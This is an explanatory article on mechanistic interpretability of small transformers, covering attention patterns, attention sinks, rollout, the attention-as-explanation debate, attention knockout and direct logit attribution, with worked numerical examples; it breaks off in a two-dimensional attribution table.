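# Tracing how a small transformer reaches an answer: attention patterns, logit attribution and activation patching

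## How a small transformer turns a prompt into an answer

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and scores every word or word fragment that could come next. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers in its matrices, until the scores fit a large body of text. Nobody writes down the resulting procedure. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover it from the trained network. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

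Researchers in this area often pick a single prompt and try to find which internal parts of the model produced its answer. Their oldest tool is the attention pattern, a table of weights that gives how much each position in the text draws on each earlier one. Direct logit attribution splits the answer's score among the model's parts. Activation patching replaces an internal value with one from a run on a different prompt and measures how the answer changes. These are three different quantities, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how the model works.

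### A sentence with two names

The standard test case is a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". Kevin Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2023. *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) recounts that Wang's team found a circuit of 26 attention heads for the task in GPT-2 small, the smallest of the GPT-2 models OpenAI released in 2019.

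Both names occur in the prompt, and either would be grammatical. "Mary" is the better answer because "John" appears a second time, as the giver. A model that chose the most frequent or most recent name would answer "John". Researchers often also run a control prompt with three different names ("When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave a drink to"), where nothing in the sentence indicates whether Mary or John gets the drink.

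The model's score for a possible next token is that token's logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total over the whole vocabulary. In the ratio of two probabilities that total cancels:

p(Mary) / p(John) = e^(logit(Mary) − logit(John))

The exponent on the right is the logit difference. Suppose Mary's logit is 16 and John's is 13. The difference is 3, so the model gives "Mary" about 20 times the probability of "John". Adding 5 to every logit would change neither the probabilities nor the difference. A component that raises the logits of all personal names equally, perhaps because the grammar calls for a person, also leaves the difference unchanged. The logit difference is therefore a good measure only of the choice between the two names, and it could be 3 even if the model's top prediction were "the".

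### From tokens to a stream of vectors

A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, the units of the model's vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. A common name and the space before it form a single token, so the example prompt has 14 tokens: 13 words and a comma. The model looks up a vector for each token in its embedding matrix and adds a second learned vector for the token's position in the sequence. In GPT-2 small, each vector has 768 numbers, so the prompt becomes a table with 14 rows and 768 columns.

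Let x_0 be any one of these rows. Each row keeps its place for the rest of the computation, and each layer adds to it. Elhage and colleagues call the running total the residual stream. A layer consists of an attention block followed by an MLP block (multilayer perceptron, a plain feed-forward network). Both blocks "read" from the stream by multiplying a normalised copy of it by a matrix, and "write" to it by adding a vector, which is the only way the stream changes.

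The model predicts the answer at the last position, which starts as the word "to". At x_0, the vector there contains no information about Mary or John. A model with no layers would have to predict from "to" alone, and Elhage and colleagues point out that such a model can at best reproduce how often one token follows another, like "Obama" after "Barack". Adding MLP blocks would not change this, because an MLP works on each position separately. Only attention heads move information between positions, so if the final scores depend on Mary having come up earlier, information about her must have reached the last position through at least one head.

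### Where a head reads and what it copies

An attention block contains several heads that run side by side, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small. Each head has four matrices of its own. With two of them it computes a query vector for the position it writes to and a key vector for every position it could read from:

q_i = W_Q x_i and k_j = W_K x_j

The matching score is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the head's width. A softmax over only position i and the positions before it turns the scores into weights a_ij that add up to 1. Suppose that for the final "to", a head's scores are 4 for "Mary", 2 for the first "John" and 0 for each of the other twelve positions. Since e^4 is about 54.6 and e^2 about 7.4, the weights are 0.74 for "Mary", 0.10 for "John" and under 0.02 for each of the rest.

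The other two matrices determine what travels. The head computes a value vector v_j = W_V x_j at each position, averages the values using the weights, and multiplies the result by an output matrix:

head output at i = W_O (Σ_j a_ij v_j) = Σ_j a_ij (W_O W_V x_j)

The right-hand form shows why the two jobs can be separated. Queries and keys enter only through the weights a_ij, which determine where the head reads. Researchers call this part the query-key (QK) circuit. Once the weights are fixed, the product W_O W_V determines what a source position contributes, and this part is called the output-value (OV) circuit. With the weights above, the head multiplies the vector at "Mary" by W_O W_V and adds 0.74 times the result. Depending on W_O W_V, this could raise or lower the logit of "Mary", even with the same attention weights.

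The vector at "Mary" can also hold information about other tokens. By the middle layers it contains everything that earlier heads and MLPs have added at that position, and Elhage and colleagues believe that models often reserve parts of the stream for information about tokens at other positions. The stream has room for this because each head in GPT-2 small has a width of 64, so it can write only within a 64-dimensional subspace of the stream's 768 dimensions. Two heads can therefore write to the same position without disturbing each other.

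An MLP block is easier to describe than an attention block but harder to interpret. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, the neurons (3,072 in GPT-2 small, four times the stream's width). It then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each neuron and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to a width of 768. Each neuron can be viewed as a pattern detector paired with a fixed vector, which it adds to the stream in proportion to how strongly it fires. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) takes this view from earlier work by Geva and colleagues. Elhage and colleagues had so little success with MLPs that they studied attention-only models, and they named this omission as a major weakness of their work.

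### The sum that makes tracing possible

Since every block only adds, the stream after the last layer L is

x_L = x_0 + all head outputs + all MLP outputs

In GPT-2 small, the sum at every position has 157 vectors of 768 numbers each, with one from the embedding, 144 from the heads and 12 from the MLPs. It also includes some constant bias vectors, which Elhage and colleagues fold into other terms. Standard code doesn't compute each head's vector separately. It stacks the results of a layer's heads and multiplies them by one large output matrix, which is faster and algebraically the same as multiplying each head's result by its own slice of the matrix and adding the products.

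Finally, the model normalises x_L by subtracting the mean of its 768 numbers, dividing by their standard deviation σ, and then rescaling and shifting each coordinate by learned amounts. It multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector u for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the dot product of its u with the normalised x_L, so the logit difference between Mary and John is the dot product of u_Mary − u_John with the normalised x_L.

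A dot product with a sum equals the sum of the dot products, so each of the 157 vectors contributes its own share of the logit difference, and the shares add up to the total. Ferrando and colleagues write out all the logits this way, with one term per component. Without the additive stream, each layer would replace the output of the one before, and there would be no such list of terms.

Their formula leaves out the final normalisation, which subtracts the mean and divides by σ. Subtracting the mean causes no problem, because it can be done to each vector separately, but σ depends on all the vectors together. Suppose one head's share before division is 6 and the rest add up to 2. With σ = 4, the logit difference is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. If another component then writes a large vector that is unrelated to either name but raises σ to 5, the shares shrink to 1.2 and 0.4, although the head's own output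 has not changed. The usual remedy is to hold σ at its value in the run under study, as Chen and colleagues do when they divide every component by the standard deviation of the full stream. The split is then exact for that run, apart from a constant, but it doesn't show what σ would have been with a component missing.

A head's queries, keys and values can be broken down in the same way. The query, for example, is a matrix times the normalised stream, and the stream is a sum, so the query is a sum with one part from each earlier component. A researcher can therefore ask how much of a late head's attention to "Mary" comes from an early head's output. In a model with two attention layers of one head each, and with the attention weights held fixed, the whole computation expands into four paths from input to logits: straight from embedding to unembedding, through the first head only, through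 the second head only, and through both in turn.

Individual coordinates of the stream are less useful. Elhage and colleagues observe that, leaving normalisation aside, rotating the stream and every matrix that touches it to match would leave the model's outputs unchanged. The architecture therefore doesn't guarantee that coordinate 200 of the 768 has any meaning. A direction does have meaning if it connects to something else in the model, as u_Mary − u_John does.

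### Recording a value and replacing it

The sum describes a finished computation. If a researcher deletes an early head's vector, the sum loses one of its 157 terms, and the outputs of all later heads and MLPs also change, because their inputs included that vector. This is why observing an activation (any value a run produces inside the model) is different from intervening on it.

A researcher can observe a model by running it normally, storing the activations and analysing them afterwards. Attention patterns and direct logit attribution are both observations of this kind. Activation patching is an intervention, in which the researcher overwrites an activation during a run and lets the model recompute everything that depends on it.

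The weight of 0.74 that the head puts on "Mary" does not show whether the head decides the answer, has its output cancelled by a later component, or carries something irrelevant. If overwriting the head's output lowers the logit difference from 3 to 1, the answer did depend on that output, at least given what the researcher put in its place. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, likewise note that visualised attention indicates where information may flow but not whether the prediction needs it. They say much the same of probes, simple classifiers that researchers train to read information from activations, because finding the information does not explain how the model uses it.

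Interventions also take more computation than observations. A single forward pass (one run of the model over a sequence of tokens) provides every observation. Replacing each of GPT-2 small's heads in turn takes 144 passes per prompt, and replacing the stream at each of 14 positions in each of 12 layers takes 168.

### Steps inside one pass and steps across tokens

GPT-2 small runs through its 12 layers once per prediction, and a component can use only what earlier layers have written. If an answer depends on an intermediate result, that result has to be in the stream some layers before the end. Even the example with Mary and John may need one, since some component has to detect that "John" is repeated before anything at the last position can use that information. The number of layers therefore limits how many such steps can build on one another. Elhage and colleagues found that induction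 heads, which continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text, develop only in models with at least two attention layers.

To generate text, the model adds its predicted token to the end of the sequence and runs again. In an example from the documentation for nnsight, a software library, GPT-2 continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "the middle of", which takes three tokens and so three passes. Each new token goes through all 12 layers, and attention gives it access to what the model computed at earlier positions. A written chain of thought relies on this. Anyone tracing an answer can find an intermediate result inside one pass only in the activations, while a step across tokens also leaves visible text.

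### What counts as small, and why researchers start there

Transformers described as "small" vary about a thousandfold in parameter count. With a residual stream of width d, an attention block has 4d² parameters and an MLP block has 8d², so a layer has roughly 12d². Two layers of width 128 have about 393,000 parameters, and a vocabulary of a few hundred symbols brings the total near half a million. Researchers train models of this size themselves, on artificial tasks where they know in advance which intermediate steps a correct solution needs. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of width 768, which have 85 million parameters, and its embeddings bring the total to 124 million. Qwen2.5-0.5B, which Alibaba released in 2024, is at the upper end of the range, with 24 layers and 494 million parameters.

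The Qwen model's stream is also a sum of vectors, 361 in all. Unlike in GPT-2, the 14 heads in each layer share two sets of keys and values, and normalisation divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean first.

Researchers choose small models partly because they are cheaper and simpler to study. Neel Nanda, who created the TransformerLens library, writes that many important open problems in the field need only a small model in a free online notebook. Elhage and colleagues began with models of at most two layers because GPT-3, the large model of the day, had 96. They hoped to find patterns that would recur in bigger models.

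There is some evidence that the patterns do recur for this task. Chen and colleagues used an attribution method that traces credit for the answer back to the input tokens. In GPT-2 small, the first mention of the repeated name kept its credit and the second lost it. This contrast did not appear in control prompts with three different names. They then found the same contrast in five Pythia models, ranging from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. This is decent evidence that one mechanism carries over, but it comes from one method and one family of models, and it provides little evidence about how mechanisms for other tasks scale.

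### Software for recording and replacing activations

The basic tool is the hook, a function that a researcher attaches to a part of the model. It runs whenever that part produces an output, and it can store the output or replace it. In TransformerLens, `run_with_cache` runs a prompt and returns the logits and the stored activations, and `run_with_hooks` runs a prompt with the researcher's replacements applied.

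Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, described the choice of library as a trade-off. TransformerLens had rewritten every supported type of model in one common form with the same names for the parts, so a script for GPT-2 would also run on a Llama model. However, each new type of model required manual work, and there was a risk that the copy would differ numerically from the original. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that the errors in Mixtral's logits at half precision had a standard deviation of about 0.002. Mixtral is a much larger model, of a kind in which small errors can grow. Errors of that size are negligible compared with a logit difference of 3, but they would matter when measuring effects of a few thousandths.

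NNsight instead runs the original code from Hugging Face, the platform from which most researchers download open models. It produces the same numbers as the original code and keeps the same component names, which vary between models. For example, the list of layers is "transformer.h" in GPT-2 and "model.layers" in Llama. Changes to the Hugging Face code can also affect researchers' experiments. When version 4.54 of its library changed the format in which Llama and Qwen layers return their output, many interpretability experiments went wrong without any error message, according to Dumas.

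Dumas's own library, nnterp, is built on NNsight and gives model parts standard names without changing the computation. When it loads a model, it checks, among other things, that attention weights sum to 1 and that interventions change the output. Dumas calls these sanity checks, not guarantees. Reading attention patterns requires a special setting because the fast implementations of attention do not expose the weights, and nnterp cannot yet provide the patterns for some models. It also does not give direct access to queries, keys and values, which is still on the list of wanted features for nnterp 1.3.0.

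The trade-off has since narrowed. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) announced on 17 April 2026 a new default way of loading some 9,000 models, which wraps the Hugging Face original and adds uniform names. The older rewritten versions still work, but the maintainers plan to remove them in the next major release. NNsight has reached version 0.8.4, with files dated 23 November 2026.

TransformerLens 3 loads weights differently from earlier versions, which can mislead anyone who compares new numbers with old ones. The old loader silently merged the learned part of each normalisation into the next matrix, removed the mean from whatever each component writes, and subtracted the vocabulary's average vector from every u. The new loader leaves the weights as they are unless the researcher turns on TransformerLens's compatibility mode. Subtracting the average vector shifts all logits at a position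 by the same amount, so the logit of "Mary" can differ between the two loaders while its lead over "John" stays the same.

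## What attention patterns show about an answer

An attention pattern is cheap to obtain and comes as a table that anyone can look at. Written as one formula, the weight that position i puts on position j in a given head is

a_ij = e^(s_ij) / Σ_(k ≤ i) e^(s_ik), where s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d_head

Here d_head is the head's width. For the 14-token sentence about Mary and John, each head's attention weights form a 14-by-14 table. The 91 cells for attention from a position to a later one are zero. GPT-2 small produces 144 such tables for the prompt, one per head.

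### Heat maps and line diagrams

CircuitsVis, a library for notebooks, draws a pattern as a heat map. Each row is a position the head writes to, each column is a position it reads from, and a stronger colour means a larger weight. BertViz, which Jesse Vig released in 2019, prints the prompt in two parallel columns and draws lines from each token on the left to the tokens on the right that it reads from. Line diagrams are useful for following a single word, but a heat map is better for seeing what a head does across the whole prompt. For example, a stripe just below the diagonal means the head reads from the previous token at every position.

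The model predicts the next word from the last position, so the bottom row bears most directly on the answer. The other rows affect the answer only if a later head carries their results to the last position. The top rows also look more selective than they are, because their weights are split among fewer positions. The first row's only weight is always 1. A head that attends equally to every available position would put 0.5 on each position in the second row, but only about 0.07 on each position in the fourteenth.

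Many attention patterns look like grammatical relations. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe a 2019 study in which Clark and colleagues examined BERT, a Google model that reads text in both directions, and found heads that linked verbs to their objects ("baked" to "cake") and pronouns to the nouns they stood for. Such patterns encouraged researchers to treat attention as an explanation of the output, though few stated this assumption openly.

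### What one weight measures

A head's output at position i is Σ_j a_ij (W_O W_V x_j), where the weight a_ij is the fraction of position j's value vector that is added to the sum. The weight doesn't show what that vector contains or whether any later layer uses it.

Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention weight on "When" and 0.1 on "Mary". If the vector W_O W_V x_j has length 0.1 at "When" and length 5 at "Mary", the head adds a vector of length 0.09 from "When" and one of length 0.5 from "Mary". A heat map would show almost all the weight on "When", although the contribution from "Mary" is more than five times as large.

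In *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues proposed measuring this length, ‖a_ij W_O W_V x_j‖ (with the value bias included), instead of the weight alone. They tested it on BERT with 992 Wikipedia passages. Earlier work had found that BERT puts very large weights on the separator token that follows each passage in its input, but that changing those weights barely affected its predictions. The largest of these weights tended to fall on the shortest vectors, which explains why changing them had little effect. Across heads and positions, the separator's weight and the length of its vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words.

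In the same measurements, common words had shorter vectors than rare ones, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and its vector's length. The attention weights alone would not have shown this pattern, because they had almost no relation to frequency (0.06).

Weighting by length still leaves out direction. A vector of length 5 that is perpendicular to u_Mary − u_John adds nothing directly to the logit difference, and two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. Weighting by length is a good way to rule out positions that contribute almost nothing, but it doesn't show whether a large contribution favours "Mary" or "John".

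### Attention sinks

In GPT-2 and most other decoder models, the largest attention weights usually fall on the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call this an attention sink. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) measured it in the 124-million-parameter model on 300 snippets of film reviews, maths problems and code, each cut to 40 tokens. In layers 4 to 11, positions in the second half of each snippet put 0.563 of their attention weight on the first position, averaged over all heads.

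One common explanation for attention sinks is that the softmax forces the weights to add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to read must still put its weight somewhere. If the first token's value vector is short, putting the weight there leaves the residual stream almost unchanged. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) derives this from the triangle inequality, which limits the length of the weighted sum to at most Σ a_ij ‖v_j‖. With 0.95 of the weight on a vector of length 0.1 and 0.05 on vectors of length 5, the sum's length is at most 0.345. The measurements by Kobayashi and colleagues fit this explanation for BERT's separator token. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) cites similar findings for the first token in decoder models and adds that sinks may be useful because they slow the mixing of information between positions.

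However, *BOS Summary* (2026), which concerns models that take both images and text, cites an analysis in which the sink carries global information that affects the output. Checking the length of the value vector is therefore safer than assuming it is small.

The mechanism that draws attention to the first position is fairly well understood in GPT-2. The model's queries include a learned constant, the query bias b_Q, which the simpler formula q_i = W_Q x_i omits. This bias adds b_Q · k_j to every score for position j, whichever position the query comes from, and the added term is far larger for the first position than for any other. Ran-Milo and colleagues traced the excess to the first position's vector in the position table, which the first layer's MLP turns into a vector with very large values in a few coordinates. Setting the query bias to zero lowered the average attention weight on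 the first position from 0.563 to 0.251. Replacing the first position's vector with the second's lowered the weight to 0.017, while erasing the first word's embedding left it almost unchanged at 0.561.

A dark column under "When" would appear whatever word opened the sentence, so it is not evidence that "When" matters to the answer. A researcher can hide the column to make the others visible, but should not rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1. If a head puts 0.95 of its attention on "When" and 0.04 on "Mary", rescaling would turn the 0.04 into 0.8, and a head that does almost nothing would appear to attend mainly to "Mary".

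This mechanism does not explain sinks in all models, because many have sinks despite having no query bias or encoding position differently. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general explanation. Attention averages value vectors, which makes their variance differ systematically between the first position and later ones, and a few very active MLP neurons amplify the difference. The researchers produced sinks at positions of their choice by changing which positions could attend to which.

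### Attention rollout

Norm weighting corrects an attention pattern within one layer, but it doesn't account for the mixing of information across layers. By layer 8, the vector at "Mary" also holds whatever earlier heads copied there, so an attention weight on that position applies to the whole mixture, not just to the token "Mary".

Attention rollout tries to trace the mixture back to the input words. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average each layer's patterns over its heads to get one matrix W. They then average W with the identity matrix I, to allow for the stream that passes the attention block unchanged, and multiply the results across layers:

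A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I, and rollout = A_L · A_(L−1) · … · A_1

In an example with two tokens and two layers, both layers have the same attention pattern. The first token can read only from itself, so its row is (1, 0). The second token's row is (0.6, 0.4), which becomes (0.3, 0.7) when averaged with the identity matrix's row (0, 1). After the second layer, the second position's share from the first token is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51, and its share from itself is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. In the first sum, 0.3 × 1 is the share the second layer reads from position 1, and 0.7 × 0.3 is the share the first layer had already moved to position 2.

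Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. To measure each word's importance, they replaced it with an "unknown" token and recorded how much the probability of the correct class changed. Raw attention's rank correlation with this measure was 0.69 in the first layer, about −0.1 in the third and fourth, and 0.29 in the last, where rollout reached 0.71. Rollout had little advantage on a larger model that classified the sentiment of film reviews. With importance measured by the gradient of the output, the last-layer correlations were 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention.

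The weak second result is not surprising, because rollout leaves out so much. It ignores the value vectors, so it treats a sink as a real source of information. It also ignores the MLPs and the differences between heads, and it assumes an equal split between stream and attention however much a layer actually writes. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout gives the same result regardless of which class scores highest, so it could not separate the evidence for "Mary" from the evidence for "John". *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) accordingly treats its results as a description of the rollout matrix, not of how the hidden states evolve.

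In decoder models, rollout is also biased towards early tokens. In the example, the second token keeps 0.7 of its own share per layer. After 12 such layers it would keep 0.7^12, or about 1.4 percent, and the first token would have the rest. Abnar and Zuidema, whose own model had no causal mask, warned of this drift and recommended correcting for the number of positions each position can read from. *AtMan* (2023) applied an adapted rollout to generative models, where it performed well below the paper's own method, with a mean average precision of 23.1 against 73.7 on a question-answering dataset.

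### The dispute over attention as explanation

The best-known debate over whether attention explains a model's output took place in 2019 and mostly concerned models other than transformers. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studied models for text classification, question answering and natural language inference. Most of them used a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that processes the text word by word in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer took a weighted average of these vectors, and the model made its prediction from that average.

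Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explained a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. Neither held consistently. The rank correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste", but Jain and Wallace found a second set that emphasised "was" and left the output at 0.01, on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Shuffling the weights in this review changed the output by a median of 0.006. Spotting diabetes in hospital records was an exception. A few words decide the positive cases there, and changing the weights did change the prediction.

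Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether attention weights at least rank the attention layer's own inputs by importance. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others and checked whether the predicted class changed. This usually had more effect than removing a random item, but in 84 to 90 percent of the test cases, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the class. They also removed items one after another until the class changed. For 10 of their 16 models with an encoder, removing items in order of their gradients took fewer removals than following the attention weights in more than half of the cases. They concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance.

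Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the weak correlations but objected to the experiment with alternative weights, because Jain and Wallace had picked new weights for each text separately without showing that any trained model would produce them. An average film review in the dataset has 179 words, so 179 weights feed into a single output number, and more than one combination probably gives the right value.

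Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete rival models to match the original's predictions while attending to different words. This worked, but the patterns differed less than those Jain and Wallace had found. They then used the weights from each model to guide a simple network that processed every word in isolation. On film reviews, this network's F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the rival's. The original weights evidently contained information about the words that the rival's lacked. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what people want from an explanation. A plausible explanation makes sense to a reader, while a faithful one describes what the model computed. Rival patterns are a problem only for the claim that attention is faithful.

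We can infer little about a model like GPT-2 from these specific correlations. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested only LSTMs, while Serrano and Smith also included convolutional encoders and models with no encoder. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the debate mainly concerned classifiers with one attention mechanism, whereas a transformer has many. In the LSTM classifiers, everything that reached the output went through a single set of attention weights, but one head's pattern in GPT-2 small covers only a small part of the computation.

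Jain and Wallace suspected that attention weights were misleading because each LSTM vector already depended on the whole text, and this explanation does apply to transformers. When they used an encoder that processed each word separately, the correlations between attention weights and gradients rose to between 0.65 and 0.81 on the classification tasks. In a transformer, the vectors start out separate and mix layer by layer, which fits the drop that Abnar and Zuidema saw after the first layer. The point about alternative weights also applies, because if two positions hold nearly the same value vector, a head can move weight from one to the other with almost no change in its output.

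*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) provides more direct evidence from a language model that was told not to use a particular word and sometimes used it anyway. Where the word was a very likely continuation, the model's average attention to the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 when it failed and 0.012 when it complied. Attention to "Do not" was 0.006 both times. Comparing these average patterns would not have revealed the failure, though averaging over heads could hide a difference in a few of them.

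Some researchers combine attention weights with other quantities. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, multiply each weight by the gradient of the chosen answer's logit with respect to that weight. This at least ties the result to a particular answer, which neither raw attention nor rollout does.

### A test on elliptic curves

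A small transformer trained on a mathematical task gives a cleaner comparison, because mathematicians know a good deal about which inputs should matter. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) trained a model to predict the rank of an elliptic curve. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank measures how plentiful its rational solutions are. All the curves in the data had rank 0 or 1.

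For each curve, the input is a list of 128 numbers, a_1 to a_128, with each a_n divided by 2√n. For most primes p, a_p records how many solutions the curve's equation has modulo p. The numbers at prime positions determine all the others. For example, a_22 is a_2 times a_11. A model could therefore read the list efficiently by concentrating on the prime positions.

The model has two layers of width 128 with four heads each, and about 500,000 parameters. Unlike GPT-2, it is an encoder, so each position can attend to positions on both sides. It makes its prediction from an extra summary position at the start. Konda trained it 50 times from different random starting points on data from 62,298 curves, and it was right about 99 percent of the time. In the first layer, 198 of the 200 heads across the 50 runs put more weight on prime positions than on composite ones. The average ratio of prime to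 composite weight in each run ranged from 2 to 50, with a median of 6.5.

So attention patterns revealed a real feature of the task in every run, but they were much worse at showing which primes mattered. For one representative model, Konda compared the attention weights with the results of activation patching, which here meant copying the vector at one position from a run on a rank-0 curve into a run on a rank-1 curve. The patch effect is the fraction of the gap between the two outputs that the copying closes.

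| Position | Patch effect | Attention weight (one first-layer head) |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.034 | under 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| 19 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 7 | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| 47 | 0.018 | under 0.01 |
| 9 (composite) | 0.016 | negligible |
| 11 | under 0.01 | 0.101 |

Position 11 has the largest attention weight but is not among the top ten positions by patch effect, while position 31 has the largest patch effect and almost no attention weight. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the weights come from a single head, whereas a patch changes what all four heads read. However, Konda reports that positions 11 and 13 get the most attention across the model's layers, so this head is not unusual.

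The patch effects are small, and the table gives no error margins. They are also hard to reconcile with Konda's main finding, that several of the model's most informative neurons compute the Mestre-Nagao sum, a known formula that adds up the a_p with weights proportional to log(p)/p. After allowing for the division by 2√p, position 11 should count about as much as position 13 and slightly more than position 31. One patching table is not enough to conclude that the model ignores a_11, especially since a_22, a_33 and other composite positions carry some of the same information. It is safe to conclude that the attention and intervention rankings disagree, and that neither directly reflects the formula.

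Direct logit attribution across the 50 runs showed that the second layer's MLP made the largest direct contribution to the difference between the two output scores, 3.2 times that of the first layer's MLP and 7.5 times that of an individual head. All heads together accounted for less than 15 percent of the variance in the output. The heads are still necessary, because the summary position starts with no information about the curve and only heads can bring any there. Their direct contributions are small because the MLPs turn that information into a score.

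A separate classifier could tell the two ranks apart almost perfectly using only 20 of the 512 neurons in the second MLP, scoring 0.992 where 0.5 is chance. Selecting neurons by the size of their output weights would have missed these 20. None of them was among the ten neurons with the largest weights, and the top five together did no better than chance.

### Attention knockout

A pattern can still suggest a precise hypothesis, for instance that the last position gets the name from "Mary" in the middle layers. Attention knockout tests it by cutting the connection between the two positions. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method under this name. The researcher sets the score s_ij to minus infinity before the softmax. Since e^(−∞) = 0, the weight a_ij becomes zero, and position i receives nothing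 from position j through that head. The model then computes everything downstream as usual, and the researcher measures how the answer changes.

This changes the attention weights in the same way as Serrano and Smith's zeroing and rescaling. The softmax redistributes the blocked weight among the remaining positions. In the earlier example, with 0.74 on "Mary" and 0.10 on "John", blocking "Mary" would raise the weight on "John" to 0.38.

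Geva and colleagues studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should continue with "Apple". They used the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. They blocked the last position from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") in every head across a window of neighbouring layers (nine in GPT-2). In the middle-to-upper layers, this cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the other words cut it by 35 to 45 percent, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The models apparently move information about the relation ("is owned by") to the last position first, then retrieve the matching fact about the subject.

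Knockouts block attention across a window of layers because information can travel by more than one route. If one layer can't read from "Mary", the next one may, or a position in between may pass the information on. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024), which studies a small model that finds paths through trees, blocks two layers together for the same reason. A knockout in a single layer that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that a connection is unimportant.

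Knockouts, which block a head's attention to chosen tokens, sometimes confirm what an attention pattern suggests. *Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) studied how Qwen3-14B, a much larger model, assigns diagnosis codes to hospital records. At points where the model chose between similar codes, one head put 0.33 of its attention on earlier mentions of the rival code, compared with 0.02 for random heads. Blocking the head from reading those mentions removed its entire effect on the choice, while blocking comparable text elsewhere removed none of it.

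The agreement can be much poorer across many heads. In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) examined a 421-million-parameter encoder that picks one of several options, each with a short name and a description. When they moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, a version they had fine-tuned chose the option with the right name in 67 percent of 320 test questions. They then prevented the position where the model scores each option from attending to that option's name in layers 14 to 17 of 28. The rate fell to 16 percent, while accuracy with the names correctly placed stayed at 90 percent.

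The amount of attention to the names was a good guide to which layers mattered (rank correlation 0.73), but gave almost no indication of which individual heads did (0.01). Removing the most influential head changed the rate by only 9 points, so no single head was responsible for much of the behaviour. The test questions were synthetic and the study covered one architecture, so these figures may not hold elsewhere.

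Khan and colleagues had also trained versions of the model on examples with shuffled names, which taught these versions to follow the descriptions. The names misled them in only 11 to 16 percent of cases, but in 56 to 58 percent when the researchers blocked the connections to the descriptions. The retrained models were therefore still using the names, but the descriptions had more influence on their answers.

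## Direct logit attribution: splitting the answer's score among components

Direct logit attribution scores each component by how far its output alone moves the logit difference towards the right answer. A head's score indicates whether the vector it copies favours "Mary" or "John", which attention weights don't show.

### From the stream's sum to a list of scores

The logit difference is the dot product of u_right − u_wrong with the normalised final stream x_L at the last position. A researcher can apply the normalisation's mean subtraction and learned rescaling to the unembedding side instead, and the dot product comes out the same. This means multiplying each coordinate of u_right − u_wrong by its learned factor and then subtracting the average of the resulting numbers from each of them. Call the outcome δ, the answer direction. Then

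logit difference = (x_L · δ) / σ + b

where b is a constant that comes from the learned shift. Since x_L is a sum of component outputs c, the logit difference is a sum too:

logit difference = Σ_c (c · δ) / σ + b

The term (c · δ) / σ is the direct logit attribution of component c. A positive score means that the component's output favours the right answer, and a negative score means that it favours the wrong one.

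Adding up the components' scores and comparing the total with the model's own logit is a good test of the code. Gao and Gao (2026) did this in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* for language models with three to four billion parameters. On each prompt, the contributions summed to within 0.05 nats (the natural-logarithm unit used for logits) of the model's logit.

### A worked example in two dimensions

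Suppose the residual stream has only two coordinates, the answer direction is (2, −1), σ is 1, and the embedding and the constant contribute nothing. Two heads and an MLP write to the last position, followed by a head in a later layer.

| Component | Output | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (1, 0) | +2 | 2 |
| Head B | (0, 1) | −1 | 1 |
| MLP | (0.5, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Later head C | (−1, 0) | −2 | −1 |

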